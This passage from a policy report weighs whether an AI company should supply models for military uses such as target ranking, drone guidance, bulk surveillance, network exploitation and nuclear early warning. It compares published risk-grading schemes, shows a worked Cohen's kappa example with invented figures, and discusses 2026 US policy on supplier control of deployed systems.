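Whether AI may summarize intercepted messages depends on whose messages they are. A few thousand radio exchanges a day fit the stated purpose, but millions of phone calls do not. The company can check the volume in its billing records, much as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. The conditions should specify the kind of source, cap the volume, and require each summary to link to the original, because a summary can present a sarcastic remark as a threat.

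Lenient readers accept lawful intelligence work on foreign civilians, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits generally allow. Strict readers apply Microsoft's broader rule instead.

Whether ranking targets is an acceptable use depends on how carefully an officer reviews each target before approving it. Suppose the army wants to approve 1,000 targets a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 167 hours, which requires 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one officer could finish in under six hours. A company that asks how many officers review these targets, and for how long, can estimate the time spent on each one without seeing the targets.

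The most useful condition is a test with planted errors, in the terrain where the army will fight, before delivery and before each new version. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest images that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. It argues that oversight should depend on how a system behaves, not on what its makers intended.

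No precedent sets an acceptable error rate, so the company could compare the officers' error rate when they use the model with their rate when they work without it. A lenient reader would permit the ranking without a test, because the law allows it and a person decides. A strict reader would say that approving something in seconds isn't deciding, and would refuse the system as an autonomous weapon.

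### Four requests that need review or refusal

A refusal at step 2 would normally end the procedure, but the table includes the later steps to show whether they also support refusal.

| Step | Steering a drone that has lost its radio link | Searching bulk data on citizens | Finding flaws in an enemy network | Advising on nuclear early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Adapted model on board; unclear whether it can change targets | Ordinary model linked to bought location and browsing records | Ordinary model with hacking tools; army has not named the network | Adapted model merges satellite and radar data into one report |
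| Forbidden list | Forbidden if the drone chooses people to attack | Forbidden as domestic mass surveillance | Not listed | Forbidden as the only source of warning |
| Component | Essential and tailor-made | Not a weapon | Essential to any attack that follows | Essential and tailor-made |
| Dual use | Not exempt | Exempt as a product, but the use is forbidden | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Customer | No finding | No finding, but the people at risk are its own citizens | No finding | No finding |
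| Closeness | Very close | Very close | Close | Very close |
| Enforceability | Only before delivery | Poor, because the searches are secret | Poor, because the army can reuse a flaw | None in the minutes that matter |
| Decision | Refer to review | Refuse | Refer to review | Refuse |
| Main precedent | BAE's integration work on the Minuteman | Microsoft's rule on mass surveillance | The purpose test for chemicals | The Soviet false alarm of 1983 |
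| Fact that would change it | The drone can pick a new target: refuse | A court order names the people: review | The network also runs civilian services: refuse | Officers also see each sensor's data without the model: review |

"Steering" a drone without a link could mean flying it home, finishing an attack that the pilot began, or looking for a new target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has dealt with lost links since its first version in 2012. FAS's *Weapons autonomy*, a summary of that version, lists degraded communications among the failures that could cause unintended attacks. The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous drone that loses its link from attacking any target an operator had not already selected.

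A lenient reader would permit the adaptation on those terms. A strict reader would answer that keeping to the pilot's target can require the model to make a choice. If the pilot's chosen truck drives behind a building and two trucks come out, the model has to pick one. Experts disagree about such cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, blames the Pentagon's difficulties partly on the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons".

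The reviewers should therefore test the assembled drone before the company hands over the model, because the company cannot withdraw it afterwards. They could require the drone to break off the attack whenever it loses sight of its target. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene and where nobody can reach it, so the safeguard has to work without a communications link. A company with OpenAI's rule against installing models on devices in the field would already have refused to supply the model.

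The Pentagon's own approval would be a weak substitute for this review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its approval process.

Readers disagree about where the harm lies in searching bulk data on citizens. A lenient reader can say that software that discards most records unread exposes fewer people's private lives to human view than a team of analysts would. A strict reader objects that the state gains the ability to find anyone who fits a pattern, no matter who reads the results. The strict argument is stronger when an army does the searching, because police can investigate suspects under a judge's supervision.

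The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) bars national security agencies from "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but, as Amodei pointed out, agencies can buy Americans' records without a warrant. A company that wants to refuse searches of those records has to prohibit them explicitly in its own terms.

Finding network flaws has the least precedent of the eight uses. A lenient reader would say that finding a flaw harms nobody and that defenders do the same work every day. A strict reader would say that a working method for breaking into a particular network is a tailor-made part of an attack. The purpose test for chemicals helps because the same flaw might be used to disable a radar, which is a lawful military aim, or to cut power to a hospital, which generally is not.

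The enemy's software may also run on civilian computers elsewhere. The U.S. National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted hospitals across England. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw. The reviewers could require the army to put every flaw the model finds through a similar process.

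A model added to an early-warning system as an extra check can make false alarms harder to catch. If it merges all the sensor data into one report, the person reading it lacks the kind of independent reason for doubt that Petrov had in 1983.

A very accurate model can also produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that the model detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days it would produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be false. An officer with a few minutes to judge an alarm, who knew only that the model was right on 99.99 per cent of days, might easily believe the alarm was almost certainly real.

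A lenient reader would allow the model as one source among several. This is reasonable if the officers also receive each sensor's data independently of the model, so that fact would move the request from refusal to review.

### How published schemes grade the same uses

Governments and researchers have published several schemes for grading military AI by risk, but the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) notes that states do not share one. The scheme closest to the eight steps is in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024) by Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of Project Maven. It has five levels and builds on a model by the retired Indian general R.S. Panwar. Level 1 covers weapons too dangerous to use, such as AI that replaces human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Levels 2 and 3 cover permitted weapons of high and medium risk. Level 4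 covers decision support directly connected to fighting, and level 5 covers other support, such as personnel or finance systems.

| Request | Outcome under the eight steps | Shanahan's level, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Repair manuals | Permit | 5 |
| Fuel supply | Permit | 4 or 5 |
| Intercepted messages | Permit with conditions | 4 |
| Ranking targets | Permit with conditions | 4 |
| Drone without a link | Refer to review | 2 or 3 |
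| Bulk data on citizens | Refuse | 5 |
| Enemy network | Refer to review | 4 |
| Nuclear early warning | Refuse | 4 |

The two orderings differ sharply on citizens' data and early warning. Shanahan sorts decision support by how directly it is connected to fighting, so a search through citizens' records could be placed at the same level as the payroll system, which has "negligible risks". Early warning gets the same level as a model that helps plan an ordinary raid, because Shanahan considers nuclear potential only when grading weapons.

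Shanahan's levels are mainly a guide to how much testing a system needs, and a low level doesn't mean a supplier may provide it. The scheme also covers whether an effect is reversible, which the eight steps omit. Blocking a radar for an hour and wiping a port's computers both exploit network flaws, but only the first effect ends by itself.

Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence gives each use one of five ratings, from minor to critical, by combining the impact of a harm with its likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the use. Approval of a minor or moderate risk can stay within one part of the ministry, while a critical risk goes to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The scheme gives special attention to AI that contributes to physical attacks.

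The ministry bases the rating on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For target ranking, the greatest doubt is whether officers will check every target properly. If officials assume that they will, the system may get a modest rating and never reach the people who would question that assumption. *Supporting Resources*, a page about the ministry's risk-assessment toolkit, says the toolkit is not available to the general public, so outsiders cannot check how officials apply the scheme either.

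*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, offers a third scheme, which places each weapon in a grid of severity against likelihood. In the illustrative grid, the gravest kind of harm counts as "low" risk if its likelihood is below 20 per cent, so a weapon with a one per cent chance of causing a massacre would be low risk. They call the grid a starting point and usefully suggest that assessors treat a harm as more likely when the evidence behind the estimate is weak. For the gravest harms, moving up one likelihood band would change the risk from "low" to "high". A company could make the same adjustment when an army won't disclose its error rate.

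### Checking that two reviewers agree

Blanchard and colleagues warn that subjective ratings can lead regulators to grade similar weapons differently, or one organisation to contradict itself over time. A company can measure this by having two reviewers classify the same 40 past requests without talking to each other. The results below are invented.

| | B: permit | B: conditions | B: review | B: refuse | Total for A |
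|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| A: conditions | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| A: review | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| A: refuse | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total for B | 14 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 40 |

The reviewers agree on the requests along the diagonal, 12 + 6 + 4 + 5 = 27 of the 40, so raw agreement is 67.5 per cent.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Reviewer A permits 16 requests and B permits 14, so if they chose at random at those rates, both would permit 16 × 14 / 40 = 5.6 requests on average. The same calculation gives 2.75 for conditions, 1.575 for review and 1.05 for refusal. In total, they would agree by chance on about 11 requests, or 27.4 per cent.

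Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the reviewers get from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.675 − 0.274) / (1 − 0.274) = 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A widely used scale calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though the statisticians who proposed it admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary. Because the estimate comes from only 40 requests, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.75.

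Kappa is especially useful when most requests are easy. Suppose each reviewer permits 38 of the 40 requests and refuses two, but they refuse different ones. They agree on 36 requests, or 90 per cent, which looks excellent. Chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, however, so kappa is slightly below zero. The reviewers have never agreed on a refusal, the decision that matters most.

The company can learn more by grouping the outcomes into those that let work go ahead at once, with or without conditions, and those that stop it for review or refusal. In the first table, the reviewers agree on the group for 35 of 40 requests, with a kappa of 0.73. Most of their disagreements are between neighbouring outcomes, and only one request got a permit from A and a review from B.

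Each reviewer should also record the step that settled the request. If most of the 13 disagreements begin at the closeness step, the company needs better examples of closeness. Two reviewers with the same manager may agree because they made the same mistake, so an outsider, perhaps a former military lawyer or someone from a humanitarian organisation, could also classify a sample.

### A company's version and a regulator's version

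A company may refuse a lawful use because it thinks the use is wrong, but a regulator needs a legal basis and must treat all suppliers alike. The regulator's forbidden list would therefore be shorter and closer to the European one, covering uses banned by treaty or national statute. It would probably leave out bulk searches of purchased data until a legislature banned them. The regulator's component test would need more detail, since exporters must know in advance which adaptations require a licence.

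The regulator has better information about customers, including intelligence and diplomatic reports, but its government may also want the sale for foreign policy reasons. Closeness matters less in its version because it is deciding on a transaction, not judging its own conduct. Enforceability matters more because a regulator can inspect records and impose fines, while a company can usually only withhold its product. A regulator would also owe applicants written reasons and an appeal, which few companies now offer customers they turn down.

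Export licensing doesn't cover domestic customers like the one in the eight cases, so a regulator's version for them might have to start inside the defence ministry. In *Methods to Mitigate Risks Associated with the Use of AI*, Cooper, Copeland and Sanders propose widening the existing legal reviews of new weapons to include ethical, human-control and operational risks. Such a review could cover a ranking model that is not itself a weapon, but it would be no more independent than the force's own lawyers.

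For less than two years, the United States had a government version, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which listed prohibited uses and "high-impact" ones that needed extra safeguards. The prohibited uses included suppressing free speech, according to Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024), and some casualty estimates, according to FedScoop. The framework also forbade agencies to remove people from steps critical to informing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which would have covered some early-warning advice.

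President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 replaced that scheme. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum removing guardrails on AI* that the new text gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an earlier order as a turn toward caution after a period of light regulation. Both can be right, because the memorandum requires reliable and controllable systems but drops the detailed list of forbidden uses.

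For American suppliers, the memorandum affects step 7 most. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, but they may grant waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. OpenAI's agreement of February 2026, which leaves the company full discretion over its safety software, is hard to reconcile with the new policy.

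A company that follows the eight steps in the United States therefore can't rely on switching a model off. It can still decline the work, agree on a fixed scope in writing, and deliver a model that it has openly trained to refuse certain tasks. It can also ask for test results before supplying the next version. These measures might be enough for target ranking, but they are much weaker for intercepted messages, where the company needs to watch the volume and stop the service if the army starts recording a whole city.
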